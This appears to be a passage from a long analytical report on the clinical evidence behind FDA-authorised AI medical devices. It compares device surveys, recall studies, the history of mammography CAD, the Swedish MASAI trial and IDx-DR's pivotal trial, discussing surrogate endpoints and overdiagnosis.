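| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357, to December 2025 | Registered trials linked from FDA pages | 30 | Not given | 3 |

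In Windecker and colleagues' row, the prospective column includes the randomised trials. For Abulibdeh and colleagues, it shows 30 because four of the 34 trials described as prospective in the abstract were retrospective.

Other reviews have found similar results. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* (2026) found a formal clinical trial for 8.6% of devices, a retrospective analysis for 68.6% and no clinical testing for 22.8%. *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices* (Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,016 devices from all specialties and found that fewer than one in five cited any prospective validation.

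### Why one team found 12 publications and another 272

Abulibdeh and colleagues report peer-reviewed publications for 12 of 1,357 devices, while Lin and colleagues report them for 272 of 691. Most of the 691 devices must also be among the 1,357, so the two counts cannot be measuring the same thing.

Lin's team searched two large databases of medical papers up to three times for each device, using its name, its maker and the institutions involved. They accepted any paper that analysed the device's performance, so a retrospective test on a few hundred scans would count. Abulibdeh's team counted a paper only if it carried the number of a registered trial they had already found, so at most 34 devices could have had a paper counted. The 12 publications make more sense as a share of those 34 devices (35%). Reading the abstract to mean that 99% of AI devices have no published research would be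 badly wrong.

Both surveys also found three devices with patient outcomes, but this is largely a coincidence. Lin and colleagues counted any mention of a patient outcome in an FDA summary, giving vital signs as an example. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked at the main outcome of each registered trial and excluded physiological measurements that had no link to a clinical event. A device whose patients had steadier blood pressure could therefore be among Lin's three but not Abulibdeh's.

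Definitions also affect the trend over time. In Lin and colleagues' survey, the share of devices with "clinical" outcomes rose from 1.1% before 2021 to 11.0% from 2021 onward. Their definition of a clinical measure included efficiency and cost as well as survival, so the rise may overstate progress in showing benefit to patients. They found no change in the balance between prospective and retrospective studies.

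### Trials that the 2026 count missed

The other surveys show that Abulibdeh and colleagues' method misses studies. Windecker and colleagues found 53 prospective studies among the devices authorised by August 2024. Fifteen months later, Abulibdeh and colleagues found 30 for a list of devices about 50% longer. The number of past studies can't fall, so the later search must have missed at least 20 or so. Some may never have been on the register, and the FDA's page may not have linked to others.

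The method explains much of this. A page that the FDA wrote when it cleared a device is unlikely to list a trial that began later. The Houston study of stroke software, for example, took place years after the product went on sale. The researchers also describe collecting trial numbers from 510(k) pages, so they may have missed trials of De Novo and PMA devices, which are the most likely to have been tested in trials. They acknowledge that they could not read some of the 510(k) summaries in full and did not search systematically for unregistered studies.

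Known trials also suggest that the count is too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials for only three of 1,059 radiology devices and 12 of 126 cardiovascular ones. Yet *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (2026) reviews about 30 randomised trials of AI in heart care. Some tested text messages or exercise advice for patients, which may not be authorised devices, but the rest probably cover more than 12 products. Randomised trials have also tested several programs that mark polyps during colonoscopy, including two authorised in the US, GI Genius and EndoScreener.

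Most of the missing trials measured detection, workload or the time to treatment, so adding them would raise the count of 34 much more than the count of three. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Oncology* describes the Swedish MASAI trial, in which researchers assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Its investigators called it a study of screening accuracy, so despite its size it would probably count as surrogate evidence under Abulibdeh and colleagues' rules. Three is probably too low for the number of devices with an outcome trial, but even ten times that number would be only about 2% of the list.

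### What the absence of a study means

One possible reason a device lacks a published outcome study is that its maker ran one and kept the results private. Carey reports in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that when the FDA added 211 devices to its list in July 2025, it released summaries but left out most of what the companies had submitted. For such devices, outsiders can say only that there is no public evidence.

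In other cases there is no evidence because nobody has run a study. The clearest examples are the 218 devices that had no clinical study, according to their summaries, at least up to the date of authorisation. The 180 unclear cases could belong to either group.

Unlike the absence of a trial, a trial that finds no benefit counts against a product, especially if the trial was large enough to detect a worthwhile effect. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) describes a randomised trial of software that interpreted traces of the baby's heartbeat during labour and did not improve outcomes for mothers or babies. The surveys contain hardly any such results, so they give no reason to think that most authorised devices are useless. *FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) likewise notes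 that the count of three does not mean the other 1,354 devices are unsafe or ineffective.

Each of these problems calls for a different remedy. If makers have studies that they do not publish, the FDA could require fuller summaries, which would cost little and cause no delay. If nobody has run a study, the dispute over proof of benefit is about who should pay for one and when. If a well-run trial finds no benefit, hospitals have a reason to stop buying the product. The surveys show that the first two problems are common, but not how many devices have each.

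An unpublished study is of little use to a hospital choosing software today. The team behind the 2026 count told AuntMinnie, in *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, that a lack of public evidence does not prove the FDA is neglecting oversight, since the agency also monitors devices through channels closed to the public. But they called clinicians' lack of access to that information a separate and real problem. Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, a member of the team, advised buyers to ask the vendor for the trial's registration number, its main outcome and which patients it excluded.

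### Devices that do not need an outcome trial

An outcome trial would not make sense for some of the 1,357 devices. One common type of software makes a clearer picture from a scanner's raw signal, and another measures an organ's volume or draws its outline. *Novel research and future prospects of artificial intelligence in cancer diagnosis* lists EFAI RTSuite, a program that outlines the organs at risk on CT scans of the head and neck so that staff can plan radiotherapy around them.

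If a specialist checks every outline before treatment, any difference in survival between patients randomised to hand-drawn and software-drawn outlines will be tiny, so a trial would have to be enormous to detect it. It would be more useful to know how closely the software's outlines match those of several experts, how often staff have to correct them and how much time the software saves. As with the potassium test, doctors already have good reasons to want a correct result from these tools.

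No survey has sorted the whole list in this way, but partial counts give a rough idea. Of the 211 devices the FDA added in July 2025, 58 had the product code for automated processing of radiological images. In the oncology study, 57 of the 149 devices were for radiation oncology, where much of the work is planning. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways* reports that a substantial share of authorisations are now for AI inside imaging equipment.

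Critics of the 2026 count are right that its denominator is too large, but leaving these devices out changes the result little. If image processing made up 27% of the 1,357 devices, the same share as in the July 2025 update, about 980 devices would remain, and three would be 0.3% of them instead of 0.2%. If half of the list needed no outcome trial and was left out, the share would be 0.4%.

The oncology study suggests that makers already test some kinds of software more thoroughly than others. It covered 43 devices for computer-aided detection, diagnosis and triage (CAD), which point clinicians to a possible cancer or help them judge it. Of these, 20 had a prospective study or a test with clinicians using the output, compared with only 11 of the other 106 devices. It is right to test CAD tools more thoroughly, because they can change a diagnosis directly, but more than half of them had neither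 kind of study.

It can be hard to say which group a tool belongs to. A program that measures plaque in the coronary arteries looks like a simple measuring device, but if doctors begin to choose drugs based on its readings, it serves as a biomarker. A rule on clinical benefit would therefore have to depend on how doctors use a result, not just on the product's technical category. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* (2026), a review of plaque-measurement software, warns that FDA clearance does not establish that two products give comparable readings, let alone that patients benefit. It also cites a finding that high-quality clinical trials supported only 3.2% of 277 AI devices with uses in cardiology.

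### Recalls and missing clinical studies

If weak testing lets bad products through, poorly tested devices should be recalled more often. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices. Makers issued 43.4% of these recalls within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. After adjusting for the type of company, the specialty and the period of clearance, the researchers found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for devices with it.

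A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), used Windecker and colleagues' 903 devices and found a weaker link between the lack of a clinical study and recalls. In the raw figures, makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. The researchers then adjusted for whether a device was pure software or came with hardware, along with many other features. For a typical imaging system with no reported safety problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9% without a clinical study (uncertainty range 1.6% to 16.8%) and 3.7% with one (1.2% to 12.7%). The two ranges largely overlap.

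Hardware probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. Makers recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with equipment, but only 2.1% of the stand-alone programs. A new scanner with an AI feature may well reach the market on bench tests alone, and its moving parts can fail. Lin and colleagues' list of recalls includes a weak battery, a faulty tilting mechanism and a scanner loud enough to risk damaging patients' hearing. A clinical study of the algorithm would not have prevented any of these. Hardware may also help to explain why publicly traded companies accounted for 91.8% of the recalls counted by Lee and colleagues, who did not adjust for it. It may not account for the whole gap between the studies, however, because Ren and colleagues' statistical method also pulls weak associations towards zero.

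Recalls are a poor measure of clinical benefit because they identify faults, and a program can run faultlessly for years without helping anyone. They also don't reliably detect harm. Staff notice when a scanner breaks down, but if a program misses a tumour, they may have nothing to report until the cancer appears much later, and perhaps not even then. Lin and colleagues found 489 adverse event reports covering 36 of their 691 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. They warn that the FDA's database may not capture errors in diagnosis. The recall studies are a reasonable argument for more testing of some kind before sale. But they provide almost no evidence on whether the FDA should require outcome trials, because Lee and colleagues counted even a retrospective accuracy study as validation.

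### What randomised trials of medical AI measure

Another way to look for benefit is to examine randomised trials, whether or not the product tested is on the FDA's list. In 2019 Kelly and colleagues found very few. In one, an algorithm reduced the share of the upper digestive tract that doctors failed to inspect during endoscopy. In another, software helped doctors find more small polyps in the bowel. A program for childhood cataracts was less accurate than senior clinicians, and another trial tested the detection of acute neurological events in a simulation. They described only the trial of heartbeat traces in labour as measuring clinical outcomes, and it found no improvement.

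So whether AI succeeded depended heavily on the endpoint. A program that marks polyps has a good chance of raising the number found, since that is what it does, but improving patients' health is much harder.

There are many more trials now, but reviewers still point to the same gap. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) concludes that AI systems "demonstrably change what clinicians do", but that there is much less evidence that they change what happens to patients. The review calls for multi-hospital trials large enough to detect a difference in deaths, or in deaths and organ failure combined. It also recommends that researchers state in advance how the software is supposed to help and measure that step directly.

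The second request may be more practical, because it would take many patients to show that the warning algorithm described earlier saves lives. Measuring the steps in between can also show why a product failed, for example because nurses ignored the alerts or had already called the doctor.

Success rates from published trials are also likely to overstate how well the devices work. Of the 34 devices that Abulibdeh and colleagues linked to a registered trial, 22 had no peer-reviewed paper. Some of those trials may have been unfinished or awaiting publication, but researchers and companies are generally more eager to publish good results than disappointing ones. Industry sponsored 32 of the 34 trials.

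## Breast-screening software, from computer-aided detection to randomised trials

Breast screening is a useful test of these arguments because software has helped read mammograms since 1998. The first product, a computer-aided detection (CAD) program that marked suspicious areas on the scan, went through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route. Large American studies later found little or no benefit. Newer software has done much better in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 Swedish women, although it is still unclear how many of those women are better off.

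### How CAD spread

In June 1998 the FDA approved ImageChecker, made by R2 Technology. Radiologists read the mammogram as usual, then turned on the software's marks and looked again at the marked areas. The FDA (1998) said that the software had raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80 of every 100 cancers to almost 88. The manufacturer's clinical studies had covered more than 40,000 mammograms. An expert panel had unanimously backed the product, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*.

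The FDA estimated that radiologists missed 20 of every 100 cancers, and that about ten of those 20 had visible signs the radiologist had overlooked. To raise detection from 80 to 88 cancers per 100, radiologists using the software would have to catch about eight of those ten. That is plausible if they act on every correct mark, but most of the software's marks are wrong. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) estimated that in the most optimistic case, where CAD finds one extra cancer per 1,000 women, radiologists would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find it.

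The early studies were poorly suited to showing whether radiologists could do this. Lehman and colleagues describe the favourable ones as laboratory work, which measured how often the software marked cancers on selected mammograms. In reader studies, radiologists read a set of scans with far more cancers than a normal day's work, so they have good reason to take each mark seriously. Other researchers had radiologists record a verdict without CAD and then again with it. This design can show that the marks add something, but is unlikely to show whether radiologists look less carefully when they know the software will check the scan too.

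CAD became common in the United States only after Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, increased its payment for it in 2002. In 2001, when CAD was already approved, American radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. By 2008 they were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. Lehman and colleagues put the cost at over $400 million a year.

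### CAD in ordinary clinics

In 2007, a team led by Joshua Fenton, a family doctor and researcher at the University of California, Davis, published an evaluation of CAD. It covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during those years, and all seven bought ImageChecker, the product that the FDA had approved. The team compared results at these seven before and after they adopted it, and also with results at the other 36.

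Lehman and colleagues later studied 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. Their larger, more recent study addressed complaints that the earlier research relied on outdated film and that radiologists were still learning to use the software.

| | Seven facilities before CAD | Same facilities after CAD | Lehman and colleagues, without CAD | Lehman and colleagues, with CAD |
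|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| In situ cancers found per 1,000 | 1.17 | 1.57 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 | 14.7 | 17.6 | Not given | Not given |

In the 2007 study, the fall in specificity and the 20% rise in biopsies were unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise in sensitivity could have been. Fenton's team estimated that for each additional cancer found, clinics using CAD would recall about 157 more women for further tests and biopsy 15 of them. The additional cancer might well be in situ, meaning abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk duct or lobule where they began and may never do so.

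Lehman and colleagues did not find the same loss of specificity, which suggests that radiologists had learned to ignore more of the marks. But they found no improvement on any measure or in any group of women. A subgroup of 107 radiologists who used CAD for some scans but not others found 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. One possible reason is that radiologists who trust the software sometimes pass over visible tumours it has not marked. The researchers rightly urged caution about this subgroup, because these radiologists read far fewer scans without CAD than with it.

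Neither team assigned CAD at random, so facilities or patients could have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a 2008 study in which CAD helped a single radiologist find more cancers with only a small increase in recalls. But Lehman and colleagues cite a review of ten studies, also from 2008, that found more recalls and no significant gain in cancers detected. Overall, the evidence makes a large benefit from the older software very unlikely, though it cannot rule out a small one.

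A randomised trial would have been better, and one was feasible at the time. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes a trial that enrolled 31,057 women to see whether one reader with computer-aided detection (CAD) could match two readers without it. That was a useful question for Europe, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. American clinics mostly relied on one radiologist, so they needed to know whether CAD improved that radiologist's readings.

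### What a stricter pathway did not fix

ImageChecker received most of the scrutiny that advocates of stricter review for AI devices ask for. The FDA put it in the highest risk class, reviewed clinical data and consulted outside experts. In February 1999 the agency also accepted a plan for a post-approval study, according to a record reproduced by Beudamed. Yet the studies that changed researchers' minds came from independent academics, and the first appeared nine years after approval, when CAD was already spreading fast.

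If Congress moved every AI device into premarket approval and changed nothing else, a product like ImageChecker could probably pass again, because the FDA could still accept detection as the effect the maker has to prove. A stricter pathway helps only if it also requires a controlled comparison in ordinary clinics.

Fenton's team estimated that a study would need about 750,000 mammograms to measure CAD's effect on sensitivity reliably, because so few women in any screening group have cancer. Recalls are much more common, so a smaller study can measure CAD's effect on them. At the seven facilities, the recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2%. A randomised trial with about 1,700 women in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size, though it would need somewhat more women if radiologists differ a lot in how they respond to the marks. A regulator could therefore learn from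 a fairly small trial whether software causes more false alarms, but not whether it finds more cancers.

Restricting payment may work better than restricting approval. Fenton's commentary on the 2015 results, *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, called on Congress to stop Medicare from paying for CAD. He wanted society to hold back broad investment in new medical technology until large studies had shown that it worked in practice and was worth the cost. CAD became widely used only after Medicare raised its payment, so withholding payment until there was such evidence would probably have prevented most of the waste without keeping the product off the market.

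The FDA has since relaxed its requirements for this type of software. Its record for a similar program, which marks lung nodules, dates the reclassification to February 2020, and Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)* now lists ImageChecker itself in class II. New software of this type can therefore use the 510(k) route.

### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested Transpara, a program by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Unlike most trials in the FDA surveys, it had public and charitable funding. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports how the trial worked and how many cancers it found.

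Women came to four sites in southwest Sweden for routine mammograms between April 2021 and December 2022. After each examination, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned the scans to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did.

In the AI group, Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or higher, but the radiologists turned on the marks only after reading the scan. For the about 1% of examinations with the highest scores, radiologists were told to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They still recalled only 38.9% of these women, so they were not just following the software.

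Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group, compared with 262 in the control group, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). The two groups had similar numbers of false alarms. The Swedish radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI because they read most examinations once instead of twice, whereas CAD had given American radiologists more to look at.

How staff use the software seems to matter a great deal. Hernström and colleagues mention two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which one radiologist plus AI found only 4% to 5% more cancers than two radiologists. They suggest that the larger gain in MASAI may have come from the different software, or from letting radiologists see the risk score as they read. The gain also grew during the trial, from about 20% in an early analysis of 80,000 women to 29% overall, perhaps because radiologists became used to the system.

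### Interval cancers and overdiagnosis

Finding more cancers does not necessarily benefit the women screened. Some of the extra tumours would have caused symptoms within a year or two, and finding these early may save lives. Others could safely have been left until the next screening. Some would never have caused trouble in the woman's lifetime. Finding these is called overdiagnosis, and it harms women because doctors usually can't tell which cancers are harmless and so treat them with surgery, radiotherapy or drugs.

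A count of cancers detected at screening includes harmless tumours as well as dangerous ones. A more informative measure is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, often because the woman has noticed a lump. That number should fall if software catches dangerous tumours that radiologists would have missed, but will stay about the same if it mostly finds harmless ones.

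The MASAI researchers made the interval cancer rate their main outcome. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so chance could easily explain the difference.

The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported reading was not much worse than the usual reading. The researchers decided in advance to accept an interval-cancer rate up to 20% higher. The data ruled out an increase of more than 18%, so the trial narrowly succeeded. This is good evidence that a screening programme can cut its reading work by almost half without a large increase in missed cancers. It isn't proof that AI reduces interval cancers, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026)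 quotes the researchers as saying that the trial was not big enough to show superiority. A trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a fall in the rate from 1.76 to 1.55.

Some of the publicity was less careful. ecancer reported that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the years after screening. A reader could easily take this to mean that fewer women in the AI group were diagnosed with breast cancer, but adding the cancers from the two MASAI papers shows that more were. AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) gives the numbers of interval cancers as 82 with AI and 93 without.

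| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |
| In situ cancers, all | 75 | 49 |
| More aggressive invasive cancers, all | 141 | 136 |
| More aggressive invasive cancers found at screening | 98 | 77 |
| Tumours over 20 mm, all | 82 | 96 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
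| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

"More aggressive" here means any molecular type other than luminal A, the type with the best outlook.

Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group than in the control group, but doctors diagnosed only 11 fewer afterwards. Over about two years, the AI group therefore had 65 more diagnosed cancers in total. Some of this difference may be due to chance. The rest are cancers that, without AI, would have appeared later or not at all, and the trial cannot show how many there are of each.

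Of the 65 extra cancers, 26 were in situ and only five were invasive cancers of the more aggressive types. Almost all the others were slower-growing invasive cancers, and the laboratory could not classify the remaining few. Overdiagnosis would produce roughly this pattern, but so would earlier detection, because slow-growing tumours take longer to cause symptoms.

The figures for aggressive cancers are more encouraging. The two groups had almost the same total number of these cancers, as one would expect if the randomisation worked and few of them are harmless. But radiologists found 70% of them at screening in the AI group and only 57% in the control group. This is probably the trial's best evidence that some women benefited, but it comes from combining subgroups after the fact, so it needs confirmation.

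The AI group had no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, and about half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade. Hernström and colleagues argue from this that overdiagnosis was limited. Their argument is fair for in situ disease, but 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers found at screening were grade I, the lowest grade, and some of these may have been harmless.

An expert panel went further in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. It noted that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and took this as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis. This seems too confident, since overdiagnosed cancers are also usually small and confined to the breast. A fall in large tumours would be more convincing. The AI group had 82 tumours over 20 mm and the control group had 96, but if AI made no difference, a gap at least this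 big would still occur nearly 30% of the time.

Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a statistically significant difference, but sensitivity can rise without helping anyone. In a screening trial, it is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If the software had found 76 extra cancers that were all harmless, and had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 338 out of 431, or 78.4%. A regulator that accepted higher sensitivity as proof of benefit could therefore reward overdiagnosis.

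### Why the trial did not count deaths

Breast screening is meant to prevent deaths from breast cancer, and no MASAI result shows whether AI does that. The main reason is that a trial able to show this would have to be very large. Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 screened women die of breast cancer over ten years, and that better reading of mammograms cuts this by a tenth, to 1.8. A trial would need about 740,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to keep reading the two groups' mammograms differently for much of that decade, while the software, scanners and cancer treatments all changed.

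Researchers therefore have to use a surrogate, as they do in most cancer drug trials and in trials of colonoscopy software. Interval cancers are a good but imperfect surrogate.

Tabár, Faberberg and colleagues (1987), in *What is the optimum interval between mammographic screening examinations?*, analysed a Swedish trial that compared screening with no screening. Among women offered screening, interval cancers caused much of the breast cancer mortality for those in their forties but little of it for older women, among whom many of the deaths were in women who had refused screening. Treatment has improved greatly since then, but the finding suggests that preventing an interval cancer may save more lives in some age groups than in others. Almost 38% of the women in MASAI were under 50.

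AI can also save radiologists' time, a benefit that deaths and interval cancers would not measure. If one radiologist with AI does as well as two without it, a programme short of radiologists can screen more women or give results sooner. Software that achieved the same results with half the work would fail a rule that required better health for each patient. A sensible rule would accept proof that patients do no worse, provided the maker claims only to save work.

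### What made the trial possible

The final results appeared in January 2026, almost five years after the first woman joined. Recruitment took 20 months, the last women to join needed two years of follow-up, and the researchers allowed another six months for the cancer registry to be updated. If a regulator had required the interval cancer results before the software could be sold, women would have waited at least that long for any benefit it offers.

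For a trial of this size, MASAI was unusually easy to run:

- The women were already coming for mammograms, so the researchers did not have to find them or arrange extra visits.
- The Swedish ethics authority waived written consent. Women could opt out when they arrived, and only 172 of 106,106 did.
- The image archive did the randomisation automatically.
- A regional cancer registry recorded later diagnoses, so the researchers did not have to contact the women again.
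- The AI group needed about 48,000 fewer readings, which offset some of the cost.

Few other uses of medical AI have all these advantages. Emergency departments, for example, have no regular schedule of visits and often no registry of outcomes. American makers would also find it harder to follow patients who change insurers or move between hospitals. MASAI shows that large trials of AI are feasible where a national programme already exists, but it is weaker evidence that every maker could run such a trial.

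The MASAI results may not apply in other countries. All the women were scanned on one manufacturer's machines, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of reading screening mammograms. Swedish radiologists also recall few women by international standards. In MASAI they recalled about 2%, compared with more than 10% at the American facilities in the 2007 CAD study.

### Transpara's authorisation in the United States

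The FDA cleared Transpara 1.7.0, the version used in MASAI, without relying on the trial. The clearance came on June 2, 2021, less than two months after the first Swedish women joined. The FDA's file, which Innolitics reproduces, describes a test of the software alone, without radiologists, on 9,122 archived examinations, 1,240 of which showed cancer. On ordinary mammograms, version 1.7.0 had an AUC of 0.949, compared with 0.929 for its predicate, version 1.6.0.

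Radiologists had taken part in tests of earlier versions. In a test of version 1.6.0, according to Innolitics, 18 radiologists read 240 archived examinations, and their average AUC rose from 0.833 without the software to 0.863 with it. Evidence of the same general kind had looked promising for CAD.

The FDA cleared version 2.1.0 in November 2024, long after the MASAI trial had finished recruiting. The summary it published with the clearance describes only tests of the software on archived examinations, 10,207 in the main set, and does not mention the trial. The maker only had to show that the new version was at least as good as version 1.7.2, so it did not need to cite MASAI. The trial also tested a version that the company has since replaced.

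The FDA cleared Transpara as a reading aid for doctors, and the American label does not mention the Swedish programme's use of the score to decide whether one or two radiologists should read a scan. Most American clinics already use one radiologist, so they cannot save work as the Swedish programme did. For them, the important question is whether a single radiologist does better with the software than without it, which CAD's makers never settled.

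### Trials reporting or recruiting in 2025 and 2026

An American trial called PRISM, which also uses Transpara, is designed to answer that question. It aims to include about 400,000 mammograms over two years at six medical centres, according to UCLA Radiology's *UCLA leads $16 million PRISM trial testing the use of artificial intelligence* (2026). A computer randomly assigns each mammogram to a radiologist working alone or to one who can consult the AI. The main outcomes are cancers detected and women called back. As a secondary outcome, the researchers will count interval cancers using cancer registries.

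PRISM's organisers cite the history of CAD as a reason for the trial. Its leaders, Joann Elmore and Diana Miglioretti, both worked on the earlier CAD studies. Hannah Milch, another researcher on the trial, said that the promise of the experiments behind CAD's clearance and insurance coverage "did not translate to real-world practice". The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, an American research funder, is paying for PRISM, so ScreenPoint is not funding the trial that could best establish its product's value in the US. The FDA had cleared the product years before the trial began.

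England's National Health Service has begun recruiting for an even larger trial, EDITH, which will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will cost £10 million and run for three years. That is about £14 per woman, which is very cheap for a trial, again because it uses an existing screening programme. If half the women had AI-supported reading and interval cancers were as common as in Sweden, EDITH would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 15% in those cancers, but it would still be too small to detect a modest fall in deaths.

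Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, used AI to choose women for an extra MRI scan. The women had clear mammograms but high AI risk scores. Researchers at Karolinska University Hospital enrolled them between April 2021 and April 2023, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that the rate of "early detection failure" among women who had an MRI was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not.

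This is a large effect, and the AI result led to a definite action, as the 2019 proposal recommended. But the comparison is between high-risk women with and without MRI, so it mainly shows that MRI finds cancers that mammograms miss. To show that the AI score identifies the women who benefit most from MRI, researchers would also need to know how much MRI helps women with low scores. MRI can also cause overdiagnosis, so the result needs the same scrutiny as the extra cancers in MASAI.

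## Eye screening and colonoscopy: what better detection proves

Few makers of medical AI can run a trial big enough to show fewer deaths, so it matters how well linked evidence can substitute for one. Linked evidence combines a tool's accuracy with what is known about treatment. The FDA accepted this argument for a program that looks for eye disease in people with diabetes, and the argument is mostly sound. It is much less convincing for software that marks polyps during colonoscopy, even though the polyp software had the better trial.

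### IDx-DR and its pivotal trial

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, causes more than 24,000 Americans to lose some or all of their vision each year, according to Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. Treatment works best when doctors find the damage early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should.

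In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which lets an ordinary doctor's office do the examination. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the agency had authorised, meaning that no clinician has to interpret the images. It works like this:

1. A member of staff photographs each retina twice, once centred on the optic nerve and once on the macula, the area responsible for sharp central vision.
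2. An algorithm checks the focus, exposure and field of view, and prompts the operator to retake poor photographs.
3. Separate detectors look for the typical signs of retinopathy, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits.
4. Another algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into one result. Patients with more than mild retinopathy, or with swelling at the macula, should see an eye specialist. The others should repeat the test in a year.

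The pivotal trial, run at ten primary care sites, enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no diagnosis of retinopathy. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018), a copy of the FDA's file, says the operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. At the same visit, a professional photographer took wider, three-dimensional images of each patient's eyes. Graders at a reading centre in Wisconsin judged these images without knowing the software's result.

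The company had agreed in advance to targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Among the 819 patients with usable results from both methods, the software reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. The confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be a little below the target. The software flagged all 16 patients with the most advanced form of retinopathy.

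An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the fall to 87% partly to novice photographers and partly to a more demanding reference standard. A test on archived images alone would therefore have overstated the product's performance in a clinic. Still, 87% is higher than the average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% that earlier studies found, against the same standard, for ophthalmologists who examined the retina by eye.

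### The argument from accuracy to saved sight

Nobody had to show that IDx-DR prevented blindness. The FDA's summary cites the "potential prevention of significant vision loss" if patients get treatment in time. Written out in full, the argument has six steps:

- Early treatment of retinopathy prevents much of the blindness it causes.
- Many people with diabetes miss the examinations that would find it.
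- The software detects it accurately when ordinary clinic staff take the photographs.
- More people have an examination if their diabetes clinic or family doctor offers one on the spot.
- The people whom the software flags go to an eye specialist.
- The specialist treats those who need it.

The pivotal trial tested only the software's accuracy, but doctors already had good evidence that early treatment works and that many patients go unexamined. Abràmoff and colleagues note that there is no comparable evidence for early detection of glaucoma or macular degeneration, so the same argument would not support a program that detected those diseases equally well.

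The FDA's reasoning about missed cases is weaker. It noted that retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later test may catch what the first one missed, and that some patients would also have their annual examination by an eye specialist. But the main reason to have the software is that so many patients skip that examination, and a normal result may give them another reason to skip it. IDx-DR checks only for retinopathy, and in the trial it did not flag six of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma. The argument is therefore stronger for patients who would otherwise have no eye examination than for those who use the software instead of seeing a specialist.

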